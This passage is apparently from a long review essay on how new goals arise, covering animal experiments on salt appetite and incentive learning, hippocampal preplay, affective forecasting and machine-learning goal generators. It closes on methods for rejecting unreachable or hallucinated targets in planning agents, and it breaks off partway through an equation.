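In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) propose that the rat learns which outcome the lever predicts as well as how bad that outcome was. On this account, when the lever reappears, the brain retrieves the sensation of saltiness and evaluates it according to the body's current state. This resembles successor features, with bodily needs setting the reward weights. It also explains why only the salt lever became more attractive, since salt deficiency changes the worth of salt but not of sugar.

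The rat may not need an elaborate world model for this. Dayan and Berridge suggest that the simplest mechanism is one Pavlov proposed, in which a signal comes to activate some of the same sensory areas as the thing it predicts. The lever would evoke a trace of saltiness, and the rat would respond to the lever partly as it would to salt.

Robinson and Berridge also describe the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), which adds log κ to a signal's learned reward value, where κ represents the current state of the brain's motivational circuits. When the animal is in the same state as during training, κ is 1, so log κ is zero and the learned value is unchanged. If the learned value is −4 and κ rises to 100, the new value is −4 + 4.6 = 0.6, and the signal becomes attractive. But κ has to rise for the salt lever and stay at 1 for the sugar lever,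 so the formula still depends on the animal knowing which lever means salt.

Measurements in other rats fit the idea that the brain computes the value when the animal meets the signal. Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that appears in brain cells after they have been active. Fos rose steeply in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, when salt-deficient rats saw the lever. Deficiency without the lever produced about a third of that rise or less. The role of particular chemical signals is less clear. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the same region had no effect on rats' appetite for salt, although dopamine is usually thought to drive motivation. That study measured the appetite for salt itself, so dopamine could still help make a signal attractive.

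The result is limited evidence about goals. The lever was not salty and pressing it had never produced salt, so a rat that gnawed it was not following a sensible plan to get salt. Robinson and Berridge also grant that practice with the sugar lever may have helped the rats treat a piece of metal as attractive. The experiment does establish that the value of a signal can change from negative to positive before the animal has had any good experience of what the signal predicts.

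### Byrnes's explanation

In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), Byrnes argues that no algorithm that learns about reward only from past rewards would behave as these rats did. The rats had not copied other rats, and an inborn reflex could not have involved an arbitrary lever.

His proposal divides the brain into a part that learns a world model and a genetically fixed part that issues rewards. The fixed part has to detect when the rat is thinking about salt, but nobody can say in advance which brain cells will represent that thought. Byrnes's preferred solution is a third circuit that learns to recognise thoughts of salt. Each time the rat tastes salt, this circuit receives input from the taste buds and learns which patterns in the world model tend to come just before the taste. When those patterns recur, the circuit signals that the rat expects salt, and it does the same when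 the rat only remembers or imagines salt. An innate rule then issues a reward if the rat is salt-deficient.

If a rat received this reward for as long as it thought of salt, it could keep earning the reward by sitting still and daydreaming. After readers pointed out the problem, Byrnes changed the rule so that the reward depends on changes in the rat's expectation of salt. The rat gets some reward when it first thinks of salt and more when the thought becomes a definite plan, but it gets a negative reward if it drops the idea.

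In this account, the thought of salt triggers an actual reward from an innate circuit, and the rat's critic can learn from that reward before any salt arrives. The critic therefore doesn't have to value the new state by extrapolating from old experience alone. Byrnes also considered whether the brain might run its reward system on imagined situations, as a chess program can check whether an imagined position is a win. He thought this unlikely because the system depends on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and several brain regions, and the brain could hardly run all of these on a hypothetical case.

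Byrnes has since labeled the post as deprecated, with "some kernels of truth" but many mistakes. In 2022 he revised his account of which brain areas would be involved, and noted that he had described the rats as carrying out a foresighted plan even though nibbling the lever was pointless. The general idea that an innate system can respond to the contents of a thought does not depend on those details, but the salt experiment did not test it directly.

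### When an animal has to taste first

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. The psychologists Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson studied what they call incentive learning, in which an animal has to experience an outcome in a new bodily state before its actions reflect the outcome's new value. *Animal emotion*, a review of definitions of emotion, describes an experiment that Balleine published in 1992. Rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food, either high-protein pellets or a carbohydrate solution. Balleine then tested them with the lever giving no food, so they had to rely on what they already knew. Some of the rats were now hungry, which should have made the food more valuable, but they pressed no more than the others. Rats that had eaten one of the foods while hungry did adjust their pressing to its new value.

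Rats also have to learn how thirst changes the value of a reward. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned one action that earned pellets and another that earned sugar water. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry, which should have made sugar water the more valuable reward. The rats worked harder for it only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. They have to learn about a fall in value too, since rats that learned to press a lever while hungry do not immediately slow down when they are full.

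| What the rat learned | New state | Outcome tasted in the new state | Response at the next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lever signals strong salt | Salt-deficient | No | Approaches instead of retreating |
| Pressing a lever earns a new food | Hungry | No | No change |
| Pressing a lever earns a new food | Hungry | Yes | Pressing reflects the new value |
| An action earns sugar water | Thirsty | No | No change |
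| An action earns sugar water | Thirsty | Yes | Works harder for sugar water |

*Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* (2018) reports incentive learning in mice as well, in groups of 5 to 11 animals, and links the updating of value to the orbital frontal cortex, a region on the underside of the frontal lobe.

Even the rats that needed a taste went beyond their direct experience. They had received food for pressing the lever only when they were not hungry, and had eaten the food while hungry only away from the lever. They must have combined the two pieces of knowledge, much like the rat in the maze that learned about the five-pellet box separately. But they apparently could not infer from hunger alone that this food would now be better.

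### Why the two findings differ

Dayan and Berridge suggest that the brain evaluates signals and actions differently. A signal such as the salt lever evokes the taste it predicts, and the body's current needs determine the response to that taste. When a rat considers an action, it predicts the outcome and then recalls how good that outcome was. If the rat has eaten the pellets only on a full stomach, it remembers only the value they had then, and it has to eat them while hungry to update that value.

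Experiments that use salt for both kinds of test support this view best, because the bodily need is then the same. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier reports, including one by Dickinson from 1986, in which newly salt-deficient rats failed to perform an action that would have obtained salt. They started to do so after they had tasted salt in the new state. But *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* cites work in which rats did more of an action associated with salt the first time they were deficient, with no chance to relearn its value. Robinson and Berridge explain such results by arguing that a lever with its own distinctive link to salt is a signal as well as a tool, so rats can press it because the signal attracts them.

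Salt may also be a special case. A salt-deficient animal can identify what it lacks by taste, whereas the taste of an unfamiliar pellet may not reveal how well it relieves hunger. If so, an innate response to taste is enough for salt, but animals have to learn about other foods by eating them. This explanation is compatible with Dayan and Berridge's, but it does not by itself account for the rats that failed to work for salt.

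How closely a signal or an action is tied to its outcome may also matter. Dayan and Berridge note that when a food's value changes, the value of a signal directly before the food changes quickly, while the value of a signal that only predicts another signal changes less. The same may be true of actions several steps away from the food. Dayan and Berridge also propose that long training can lead an animal to expect "something tasty" instead of one particular food. A change in that food's value would then have little effect on the expectation.

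Byrnes returned to the subject in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), which opens with the apparent contradiction and tries to fit both results into one framework. He does not claim to have proved his framework or ruled out the alternatives. An experiment could separate the explanations by giving the same rats a signal that predicts a food and an action that earns it, with equal training and delays, and changing a need other than salt.

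Incentive learning is probably the closer parallel to acquiring new goals, because pursuing a goal means acting to obtain an outcome. An agent that evaluates outcomes from memory may misjudge a goal if its needs when it reaches the goal differ from those it had when the memories formed. The would-be baker's fond memories of dawn shifts may come from a summer job at nineteen, but the same shifts might be much harder at forty with small children.

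### Paths to food the animal has only seen

To pursue a new state, an agent must represent both the state and a way to reach it. The rat hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire in order. When it later rests, they often fire again in the same order but much faster, which researchers call replay.

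Ólafsdóttir, Barry and colleagues (2015), in *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, looked for place-cell sequences for paths that rats had not yet taken. The rats could run along the stem of a T-shaped maze and see both arms, but a barrier kept them from entering either. They watched food arrive in one of the arms. While they rested afterwards, their place cells fired in sequences that corresponded to a path through that arm, which no rat had entered. The researchers found no such activity for the other arm, which was similar but had no food.

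Researchers usually test for a sequence of this kind, known as preplay, by comparing activity from before the animal's first visit with the order in which the cells fire once it is there. But the two could match even if the animal had never imagined the place, because the hippocampus might already contain many sequences and assign one of them to a new place when the animal arrives.

Some evidence supports this interpretation. *Internal operations in the hippocampus* (2013) describes preplay during sleep or rest before a run on a novel track. *A computational model for preplay in the hippocampus* (Azizi, Wiskott and Cheng, 2013) interprets such findings to mean that the sequences originate within the hippocampal network and do not depend on the senses. *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay* (2024) shows that a simulated network can produce preplay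 when its cells are connected at random within clusters. The network needs no prior map of the new environment, and new experiences later become linked to its existing patterns.

Ready-made sequences should match both arms equally well, so they alone do not explain why Ólafsdóttir and colleagues found preplay only for the arm where the rats had seen food. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* (2023) attributes the difference to attention. Its model never reactivates a location that the animal has neither visited nor examined, but it treats the rats' attention to the food as weak exploration, which counts as experience of that arm. The model reproduces the result, but the modellers themselves gave the arm with food a larger share of attention, so the simulation shows only that attention could explain the difference.

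*Exploring replay* (2025) models an animal that does not know whether a barrier is open. The simulated animal can replay a path beyond the barrier that it could take if it found the barrier open, which helps it estimate whether checking is worthwhile. The model also implies that researchers could miss some of this activity if they interpret it only in terms of what the animal currently believes.

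In all these accounts, the rats had some information about the arm they had not entered, because they could see it. The experiment is therefore about a path to a visible reward, not a goal the animal made up. It still suggests that reward can influence which unvisited places a brain represents, and so which it can evaluate.

### How well people predict their own feelings

Researchers can ask people what they expect from an experience, then ask again once they have had it. Psychologists call such predictions affective forecasting. *Do We Know What We Enjoy?*, a study of how happy people expect eating to make them, summarises the usual finding. People are generally good at predicting whether something will be pleasant or unpleasant, such as whether they will like sushi. They are worse at predicting how strong their feelings will be and how long they will last, and tend to overestimate both,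 which is known as the impact bias.

When people mispredict how strongly they will feel, the error can be modest. In an experiment from *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, people offered to divide something with a partner and predicted how they would feel if the partner accepted or refused. Those whose offers were accepted had predicted an average of 6.94 for their positive feelings and reported 6.34. Those whose offers were refused had predicted an average of 6.01 for their negative feelings and reported 5.52. Both errors were a little under half a standard deviation. *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases* (2023) also found that people predicted stronger emotions than they felt, in this case about events in virtual reality.

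Errors in duration could matter more for a choice of goal, because value adds up reward over time. Suppose a new house gives its owner 5 units of pleasure in the first month, and the pleasure halves every month after. Without discounting, the total is 10. If the buyer predicts the first month correctly but expects the pleasure to fall by only a tenth each month, the expected total is 50.

*Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024) calls it "too simple" to conclude that people generally overestimate their future feelings, because some studies find underestimates and others find accurate forecasts. It also notes that 66% of the articles in two meta-analyses focused on inaccuracy, with words such as "error" and "bias" in their titles.

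Part of the bias may come from the way researchers ask. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* describes a criticism by Levine and colleagues, who argue that people predict their reaction to an event fairly accurately, and that much of the discrepancy arises because the usual questionnaires measure general feelings rather than feelings about the event. A voter may correctly predict being miserable about an election result, yet report a good mood a week later because they answer the questionnaire during a pleasant lunch. The criticism is still disputed.

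The size of the error also depends on how researchers calculate it. *Negative Valence Effect in Affective Forecasting* distinguishes absolute accuracy (the difference between predicted and actual feeling) from relative accuracy (the correlation between them). For example, a person might predict ratings of 9, 7 and 5 for three holidays and then rate them 7, 5 and 3. Every prediction is off by 2, but the correlation is perfect, and the person would pick the best holiday.

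Many of these studies involve elections, races and other kinds of events that the participants may already know, so they are only indirect evidence about states that are new to a person. They also measure feelings at particular moments, which are closer to reward than to value. Still, the holiday example shows that an overestimate that makes no difference to a choice among imagined options can change the choice between an imagined option and a familiar one. If staying at home reliably rates 8, the person's predictions favour the first holiday, which they expect to be a 9 but which turns out to be a 7.

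## How candidate goals are produced

In nearly all the experiments so far, someone other than the agent supplied the candidate states. A value function cannot produce them, because it only scores states it receives as input. An agent that sets its own goals therefore also needs a generator to propose candidate states.

Scoring every state would take the agent too long. If it describes situations by 40 features, each present or absent, there are about 1.1 trillion combinations, which would take about 35 years at a thousand a second. Computing the best state directly from the value function is quicker. If the function is a weighted sum of the features, the highest-scoring state has every feature with a positive weight and none with a negative weight. For the would-be baker, that might be a seafront shop with long queues, no rent and no early mornings, but such a shop may not exist. A useful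 generator has to propose a manageable number of states, and a fair share of them should be possible.

Between 2018 and 2023, machine-learning researchers built several goal generators, mostly so that robots and simulated agents could practise many skills without a set task. More recent work uses language models to generate goals in words. Richard Sutton, who introduced temporal-difference learning, has outlined an agent that would build subtasks from its own features.

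### Sampling from past observations

*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) describes RIG, a method for robots that see through a camera. A user might later show the robot a picture and expect it to reproduce the scene, for example by pushing a puck to a certain spot. The robot is not given these pictures in advance, so it practices on goals it sets itself.

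The robot begins by moving at random and collecting images, 10,000 of them in most of the simulated tasks. A neural network called a variational autoencoder learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers, or code, and to redraw the image from its code. RIG fits a bell-shaped distribution to the codes and randomly draws a new code from it as the goal. The robot then tries to reach a state whose image has nearly the same code. Its reward at each step is the negative of the distance between the two codes, so the reward rises as the robot gets closer to the goal.

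A new code can fall between the codes of images the robot has collected, so the goal may be a scene it has never observed, such as the puck in a slightly different place. But a model fitted to past images mostly produces images like them. If the puck has never left the table, RIG is unlikely to generate a goal with the puck on a shelf. The range of goals grows as the robot practices, because RIG keeps training the autoencoder on the new images the robot collects.

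On a real robot arm, RIG learned to reach positions shown in pictures after about an hour of practice. In 15 pushing tests, the puck ended up an average of 4.5 cm from its target, compared with 14.9 cm for an earlier method that worked on the images without compressing them. RIG doesn't use value to choose these goals, so the robot practises moving the puck to a position without regard to whether that position is useful. The only value function RIG learns is of the V_g kind, for reaching a goal it already has.

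### Goals of suitable difficulty

Much of this practice can be wasted, because a random goal may be one that the agent has already mastered or has no hope of reaching. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a generator to avoid both. Their method, Goal GAN, counts a goal g as suitable if the agent's current chance of success is neither too low nor too high:

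0.1 ≤ P(the agent reaches g within the time limit) ≤ 0.9

A goal's reachability is the probability that the agent will reach it. Goal GAN estimates this from the agent's recent attempts and labels each goal as suitable or unsuitable. It then trains two neural networks against each other. One learns to recognise suitable goals, and the other, the generator, learns to turn random numbers into goals that the first network classifies as suitable. As the agent improves, goals that used to be suitable become too easy, and the generator produces harder ones.

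In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to reach any point in a U-shaped maze and was rewarded only when it got close to the target. The proposed goals moved along the maze as the robot's abilities grew. The robot learned faster than one whose goals were spread evenly over the whole space, because many of those goals were out of reach. In another test, a simpler agent trained in a maze with several paths, and its average chance of reaching a feasible goal rose from 1.4% in the first round of training to 98% in the hundredth.

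The generator did not need to be very accurate. In the U-shaped maze, only about 20% of its goals were of suitable difficulty at any stage. This was still better than a version that imitated all the goals the robot had recently attempted, whatever their difficulty.

Goal GAN selects goals by how often the agent succeeds at them, regardless of their worth. If the baker had a 95% chance of opening the shop, Goal GAN would exclude that goal as too easy, even if the shop would bring decades of happiness. It would include juggling bread rolls if about half the attempts succeeded. Florensa and colleagues wanted an agent that could reach every feasible goal, so they didn't need to judge which goals were worth reaching.

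A preference for goals of intermediate difficulty also helped in a text-based environment. In *A Song of Ice and Fire* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), an agent acts in a simulated kitchen by choosing among about 800 written commands at each step. Its hardest goals involve freezing and boiling water. It draws its goals only from outcomes it has already experienced. After reaching one goal or running out of time, it can pursue another from its current state, so getting water can become a step towards making steam. Choosing sequences of goals at which the agent was moderately competent, and then exploring at random, significantly improved its final performance.

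This agent reaches an outcome by accident, without having imagined it first. A separate program then names the outcome, and the name goes onto the agent's list of goals. Some human goals probably begin this way too. For example, someone might go to a pottery class to keep a friend company and end up wanting a kiln. Such accidents are a rival explanation for new goals, one that doesn't require predicting the value of an unseen state. But they cannot explain a goal that someone adopts before experiencing anything like it, such as becoming a doctor.

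### Swapping words to make new goals

Goals in words are easier to recombine than goals in pictures. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) describes IMAGINE, an agent that takes advantage of this. The agent acts in a simple two-dimensional world, where each scene contains three objects drawn from 32 types, including lions, cactuses and lamps. It can move around, grasp objects, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies. After each episode, a simulated partner describes what the agent has achieved, such as growing a blue lion, and the agent adds these descriptions to its list of known goals.

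IMAGINE makes new goals by substituting words. "Grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" differ by a single word, so the program treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. If "grasp green tree" is also a known goal, the program can produce "grow green tree". At the start of each episode, the agent is equally likely to pick a known goal or an imagined one.

To practise an imagined goal, the agent has to recognise when it has succeeded, but the partner may never have described that outcome. IMAGINE therefore uses the partner's descriptions to learn a reward function, a neural network that takes a scene and a goal and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The agent can then apply this function to goals the partner has never mentioned.

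Colas and colleagues tested agents on goals that the partner never described. Agents that imagined goals succeeded 76% of the time on average, compared with 51% for agents that did not. On goals that the partner did describe, the agents succeeded about 95% of the time in new scenes.

Most of the test goals involved growing plants, and the agent's behaviour with plants shows how imagining goals helped. The agent had learned to grow animals, which accept either food or water. Plants grow only with water, but at first the agent brought them food just as often. When it began to set itself the goal of growing plants, its reward function returned 1 only if it had brought water, so it gradually learned to bring water more often, without the partner's help.

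The agent could correct itself because its reward function had learned what growth looks like in animals and could recognise it in plants. If the function had also returned a 1 for a tree that received food and stayed the same size, practice would have reinforced the mistake. Imagined goals therefore help only if both the learned reward function and the part of the agent that selects actions generalise to them. Imagining goals raised the success rate from 0.51 to 0.76 when the network processed each object separately, but when it took in the whole scene at once, the success rate was 0.17 without imagined goals and 0.15 with them.

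Colas and colleagues also compared word substitution with other ways of generating goals:

| Generator | Share of test goals it proposes | Share of its proposals that are achievable | Success on test goals, compared with no imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | 0.87 | 0.45 | Better |
| Perfect generator | 1 | 1 | Better |
| Substitution with fewer test goals | 0.44 | 0.45 | Better |
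| Substitution with more impossible goals | 0.87 | 0.30 | No significant difference |
| Random words | About 0 | About 0 | No significant difference |

Word substitution did about as well as the perfect generator, although more than half of its proposals were impossible, such as growing a red lamp. Imagining goals still helped when the generator proposed fewer of the test goals, because practice on some imagined goals also helped with similar ones that the agent had not imagined. All the generators, even the one that produced random words, led the agent to interact more with objects.

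Word substitution missed only the test goals about flowers, because the agent had never come across the word "flower". Substitution recombines familiar features, so it cannot produce a state that is new in kind. The agent also gets more help than most people do with their plans. When it chooses a goal, the partner puts the necessary objects into the scene, whereas nobody will provide the baker with an empty shop and an oven on the seafront.

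As in RIG, value does not influence the choice of goals here. The learned reward function can detect that a tree has grown, but it contains no information about whether a bigger tree is worth having.

### Narrowing down a long list

*Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* (Bagaria and Schaul, 2023) starts with far too many possible goals and has the agent narrow them down. A designer first supplies a large set of yes-or-no features, called proto-goals. In the dungeon game NetHack, for instance, the set could include one proto-goal for every word that might appear in the game's messages.

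The agent discards any proto-goal that it has never observed or that seems unreachable from everywhere. It also discards those it cannot control, which it identifies by comparing how often it would encounter the proto-goal when seeking it and when avoiding it. Sunny weather fails this test because it comes and goes whatever the agent does. In a simple taxi game, the agent first kept goals about the taxi's location and later added goals about the passenger's location. It always rejected goals about the passenger's destination, which it could not change.

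Each remaining goal g gets a score for desirability:

u(g) = R(g) + 1/√N(g)

R(g) is the average reward the agent has received when achieving g, and N(g) is the number of times it has achieved g. The second term is a novelty bonus that shrinks with repetition. Suppose the agent has achieved one goal 100 times with an average reward of 0.3, and another goal four times with no reward. Their scores are 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The agent samples goals in proportion to their scores, so it would choose the unrewarded goal slightly more often.

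Reward affects which goals this agent considers, but only reward it has already received. R(g) is an average over past occasions, so it provides no prediction for a goal the agent has never achieved.

The agent can also build new goals by combining old ones. When it succeeds at each of two goals more than 60% of the time, it adds the goal of achieving both at once. An agent that can fetch a key and reach a door can propose standing at the door with the key. This is the same kind of step as combining the bakery with the sea, except that the agent does not estimate the combination's value from the values of its parts. The combination goes back to the evaluator as another proto-goal, and its R(g) again depends on the reward received when it occurred.

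### Turning valued features into subtasks

*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that gives value a larger role. The method is meant to let agents plan in larger steps than single movements, for example by considering "go to the hallway" as one move. Each such move is an option, which consists of a way of behaving and a rule for when to stop. Deciding which options to learn is difficult because there are far too many possibilities.

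Their agent estimates value as a weighted sum of features, and it sets itself a subtask for attaining a particular feature i. In this subtask, the agent tries to maximise the ordinary reward it collects on the way plus a stopping value for the state in which it stops. The stopping value is

zᵢ(s) = V(s) + (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s)

Here V(s) is the usual estimated value of the state, xᵢ(s) is the amount of feature i in the state, and wᵢ is the feature's current weight. The bonus weight w̄ᵢ is one of the highest values the weight takes over time. Suppose a state has an estimated value of 5 and one unit of feature i, which has a current weight of 1 and a bonus weight of 4. The stopping value is then 5 + (4 − 1) × 1 = 8. If the feature is absent, the stopping value equals the estimated value.

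The bonus prepares the agent for times when the feature will matter more. An animal that is not thirsty has little use for water, but it will need a good route to the river when it gets thirsty. If a feature's weight never varied, the agent could learn it once and would gain nothing from a separate subtask.

Sutton and colleagues illustrated the method in a grid with two rooms, a hallway between them, and a field of penalties between the starting point and the hallway. The agent loses 1 for each step in the field and gains 1 for reaching a final target in the second room. An option learned only to reach the hallway by the shortest path goes straight through the penalties. With a bonus weight of 1, the option learned from the reward-respecting subtask goes around them. Planning with this option was much faster than planning with single movements alone, while planning with the shortest-path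 option was slower.

The size of the bonus determines how much the original reward affects the agent's behavior in the subtask. With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying a bonus of 1 by one step reduces its value by only 0.01, so avoiding a penalty is worth a detour. If the bonus is 100, each extra step reduces its value by about 1, as much as the agent loses on a step through the penalty field, and the agent goes back to taking the shortest path. Similarly, someone keen enough to open a bakery may ignore what the three years of saving will be like.

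In a larger grid with four rooms and unreliable movements, Sutton and colleagues compared four ways of producing options. Planning was fastest with reward-respecting subtasks, followed by shortest paths to the hallways, and then eigenoptions, which derive subtasks from the layout of the environment without using its rewards. Option-critic came last even though it adjusts randomly initialised options to increase reward, so using the original reward was not enough by itself. Sutton and colleagues attribute this result partly to inaccurate learning in places its options rarely visited. Planning with single movements was slow at first but ended slightly ahead of every method by their measure, though they think the difference may not be significant.

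Of the methods described here, these subtasks come closest to goals derived from a value function. The agent turns a feature that has contributed to value into a goal, and it still counts the reward along the way. But Sutton and colleagues, rather than the agent, chose the hallways as targets. The bonus weight also comes from weights the agent has already learned, so it cannot reflect the worth of a feature the agent has never experienced. A subtask can still lead the agent to a new combination of features, because the stopping value applies to any state, even one the agent has never visited.

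Sutton later made this step part of a larger plan called OaK, for "options and knowledge", which he presented in a 2025 keynote talk. An OaK agent would learn to maximise reward while building new features from existing ones. It would rank the features and set itself a subproblem for each of the highest-ranked ones. By solving these subproblems, it would acquire new options. It would learn what each option leads to and use that knowledge to plan. It would also keep track of how useful each feature and option had been. The agent would start with nothing specific to a particular world, so its subproblems would come from its own experience rather than a designer's list.

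OaK would remove the need for someone to choose the hallways, but it is still a plan. In the talk, Sutton considered some steps essentially solved, while others depended on better methods for continual learning or had many ideas behind them but no specific proposal. Creating a feature also does not determine its value. A feature for "bakery and sea together" would have the same problem as the ab term in the earlier example.

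### Language models as proposers

A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing can suggest opening a bakery by the sea without any experience of bakeries. Researchers have been drawn to such models because self-directed agents need goals that are learnable and interesting, and "interesting" is hard to define in a formula. If models have learned what people find interesting, they could propose goals and filter out the dull ones.

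In a simple version of this idea, *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) gives a language-model agent tools for reading and writing files and instructs it to propose its own task if the user has not supplied one. If the user has supplied a task, the agent may refine or replace it. The agent can also save notes to a file, so one session's work can influence the next session's goals. It produces a task in words from an instruction and whatever it has read or saved, and no critic trained on its own rewards needs to score the task first.

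*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how five language models and 175 people chose goals in a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions and then guessed its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. Some of the longer recipes built on shorter ones. Players could choose any potion as often as they liked, and people received no extra payment for learning the recipes.

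People gradually explored the potions and learned to make them, though their approaches differed a good deal. Most of the models either repeated one recipe that worked or performed surprisingly poorly, and runs of the same model were much alike. Asking models to reason step by step or to imitate the human participants helped only a little. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer ones have since replaced, but Molinaro and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they tested GPT-5.4 in an online version of the human experiment.

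The game tests how players select from a fixed set of goals, so it does not measure how well models invent goals. But its results cast doubt on whether a language model can replace human judgement about which goals are interesting. A system that relies on one model to filter its proposed goals could end up with a narrow range, however many it generates.

An agent that values success and always chooses the goal with the highest estimated value would also keep repeating a successful recipe. The people in the experiment instead kept switching from potions they could already make to ones they could not. They may have valued learning itself, or expected the knowledge to be useful later. In either case, an estimate of immediate success would not predict their choices.

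A goal that a language model proposes may come partly from people, even when no user asked for it. If a model proposes the seaside bakery, the idea may seem valuable because many people have written about wanting something similar, and their preferences made the model more likely to produce it. An agent that adopted this goal would be relying partly on other people's experience to judge its worth.

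### What guides the proposals

The generators differ in what they start from and in how they choose:

| Generator | What goes in | What comes out | What guides the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIG | Images the robot has collected | A code for a similar image | Chance |
| Goal GAN | Earlier goals and success rates | A target position | Intermediate difficulty |
| IMAGINE | Descriptions of past achievements | A known or new description | Chance |
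| Proto-goals | A designer's features and the agent's history | A feature or combination to attain | Novelty, control and past reward |
| Reward-respecting subtasks | Features and their learned weights | A subtask for attaining a feature | The designer's choice of features, with value shaping the subtask |
| Language-model agent | An instruction and saved notes | A task in words | Patterns the model has learned from text |

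Most of these methods do not choose goals for their expected reward, and the same is true of much of the wider field. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports that earlier self-directed agents depend on a signal their designers built in, such as novelty, prediction error or learning progress, which is how quickly the agent is getting better at something. The paper lists reward as one of several such signals.

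This approach makes sense for practice, because a robot that may later have to push a puck anywhere should practise with a wide range of targets, not only the ones it values most. The shortage of generators guided by predicted reward therefore doesn't show that such a generator would fail, but it does mean that these experiments provide little direct support for the idea that agents get new goals from their value functions. IMAGINE proposes goals it has never achieved but does not estimate their worth. Reward-respecting subtasks do use estimates of worth, but they start from features that someone has chosen. None of the experiments has an agent invent a state, score it with a critic trained on the agent's own rewards, and pursue it because the score is high.

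A value function can only partly explain why someone has a particular goal, because the person also had to think of it, and that depends on the generator. Two would-be bakers could agree about the worth of every possible life and still end up with different goals, because the seaside shop occurs to only one of them.

Value could influence both if it acts while an idea is still taking shape, as Byrnes's account of valence implies. Someone who enjoys the thought of living by the sea may keep it in mind and add running a bakery, then drop the idea of also living above the shop. If value is a weighted sum of 40 yes-or-no features, an agent searching this way can decide on one feature at a time and find the best of the 1.1 trillion combinations in 40 comparisons.

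The shortcut can fail when features interact. Suppose a critic gives −1 to A alone, −1 to B alone and 4 to both together. An agent that starts with neither and keeps only improvements will reject A, then B, and never consider the pair. Similarly, someone who dislikes both saunas and cold water might never think of trying one right after the other, even if they would love the combination.

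## How a candidate becomes the goal the agent pursues

An agent with a generator and a value function can produce a list of imagined states and score each one. Pursuing the highest-scoring state would often be a mistake, because the score estimates how much being in that state would be worth, not what is likely to happen if the agent tries to reach it. The would-be baker may imagine both a shop on the seafront and a stall at the Saturday market. Even though the shop would be better to have, the stall may be the better goal because the baker is more likely to get it.

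### Reachability and the cost of failure

Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, give a formula for the worth of a target, their word for a state or set of states that an agent imagines and might head for. Suppose an agent in state s pursues a target g for at most τ steps. It stops after k steps, either because it has reached g or because its time has run out, and it is then in some state sₖ. The worth of the target on that attempt is

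U(s, g, τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(sₖ)

The terms before the last add up the reward the agent collects while trying to reach g. The last term is the discounted value of the state where the agent ends up, which may not be g. The agent does not know beforehand how the attempt will go, so it has to average over the possible outcomes.

For example, an agent with γ = 0.9 might have to choose between two targets, with no reward on the way to either. The far target is worth 10 and is five steps away, but the agent has only a 0.2 probability of reaching it. If it fails, it ends the five steps in a state worth 1. The near target is worth 3, and the agent is certain to reach it in two steps.

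| Target | Score if the agent ignores reachability | Score if it counts reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.9⁵ × 10 = 5.9 | 0.9⁵ × (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.7 |
| Near | 0.9² × 3 = 2.4 | 0.9² × 3 = 2.4 |

An agent picks the far target if it ignores how likely it is to reach each target, and the near one if it takes this into account. The far target is the better choice only if the probability of reaching it is above about 0.35.

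The choice also depends on how bad failure would be. If failure left the agent in a state worth 3 instead of 1, the far target would score 2.6 and the agent would choose it, even with a 0.2 probability of success. A baker who can return to an old job if the shop fails can reasonably aim higher than one who would lose everything. Rewards along the way matter too. If each of the five steps gave the agent a reward of −0.5, the far target's original score of 1.7 would fall to −0.4.

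Many planning programs leave out the probability of failure. According to Zhao and colleagues, several well-known methods treat every state their models can generate as reachable. Others estimate reachability but often get it wrong for targets unlike any in their training data.

### Impossible and blocked targets

Some imagined states have a reachability of zero. Zhao and colleagues studied them in a game on a grid. The agent has to find a sword and a shield, avoid pools of lava, and then defeat a monster. If it approaches the monster without both items, the game ends. The agent can't put down an item once it has picked it up, so it can no longer reach some states for the rest of the game.

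A generator trained on this game can produce a target state that does not exist in the game, such as a grid with no agent on it. It can also produce a real state that the agent can no longer reach. Zhao and colleagues call both kinds hallucinated targets.

| Target | Example in the game | Example for a baker aged 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable | Holding both items | A stall at the Saturday market |
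| Impossible | A grid with no agent | A shop with long queues and no customers |
| Blocked from here | Holding only the shield, after picking up the sword | An apprenticeship for people under 25 |

Blocked targets are easy to overlook because the imagined state is itself possible. Another agent could be in it, or the same agent could have reached it earlier. To recognise that a target is blocked, an agent has to consider the target together with its own current state.

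Zhao and colleagues added an evaluator, a neural network that estimates how many steps the agent would need to get from a state s to a target g. Each time the agent moves from s to s′, the network adjusts its estimate D according to a rule much like temporal-difference learning:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

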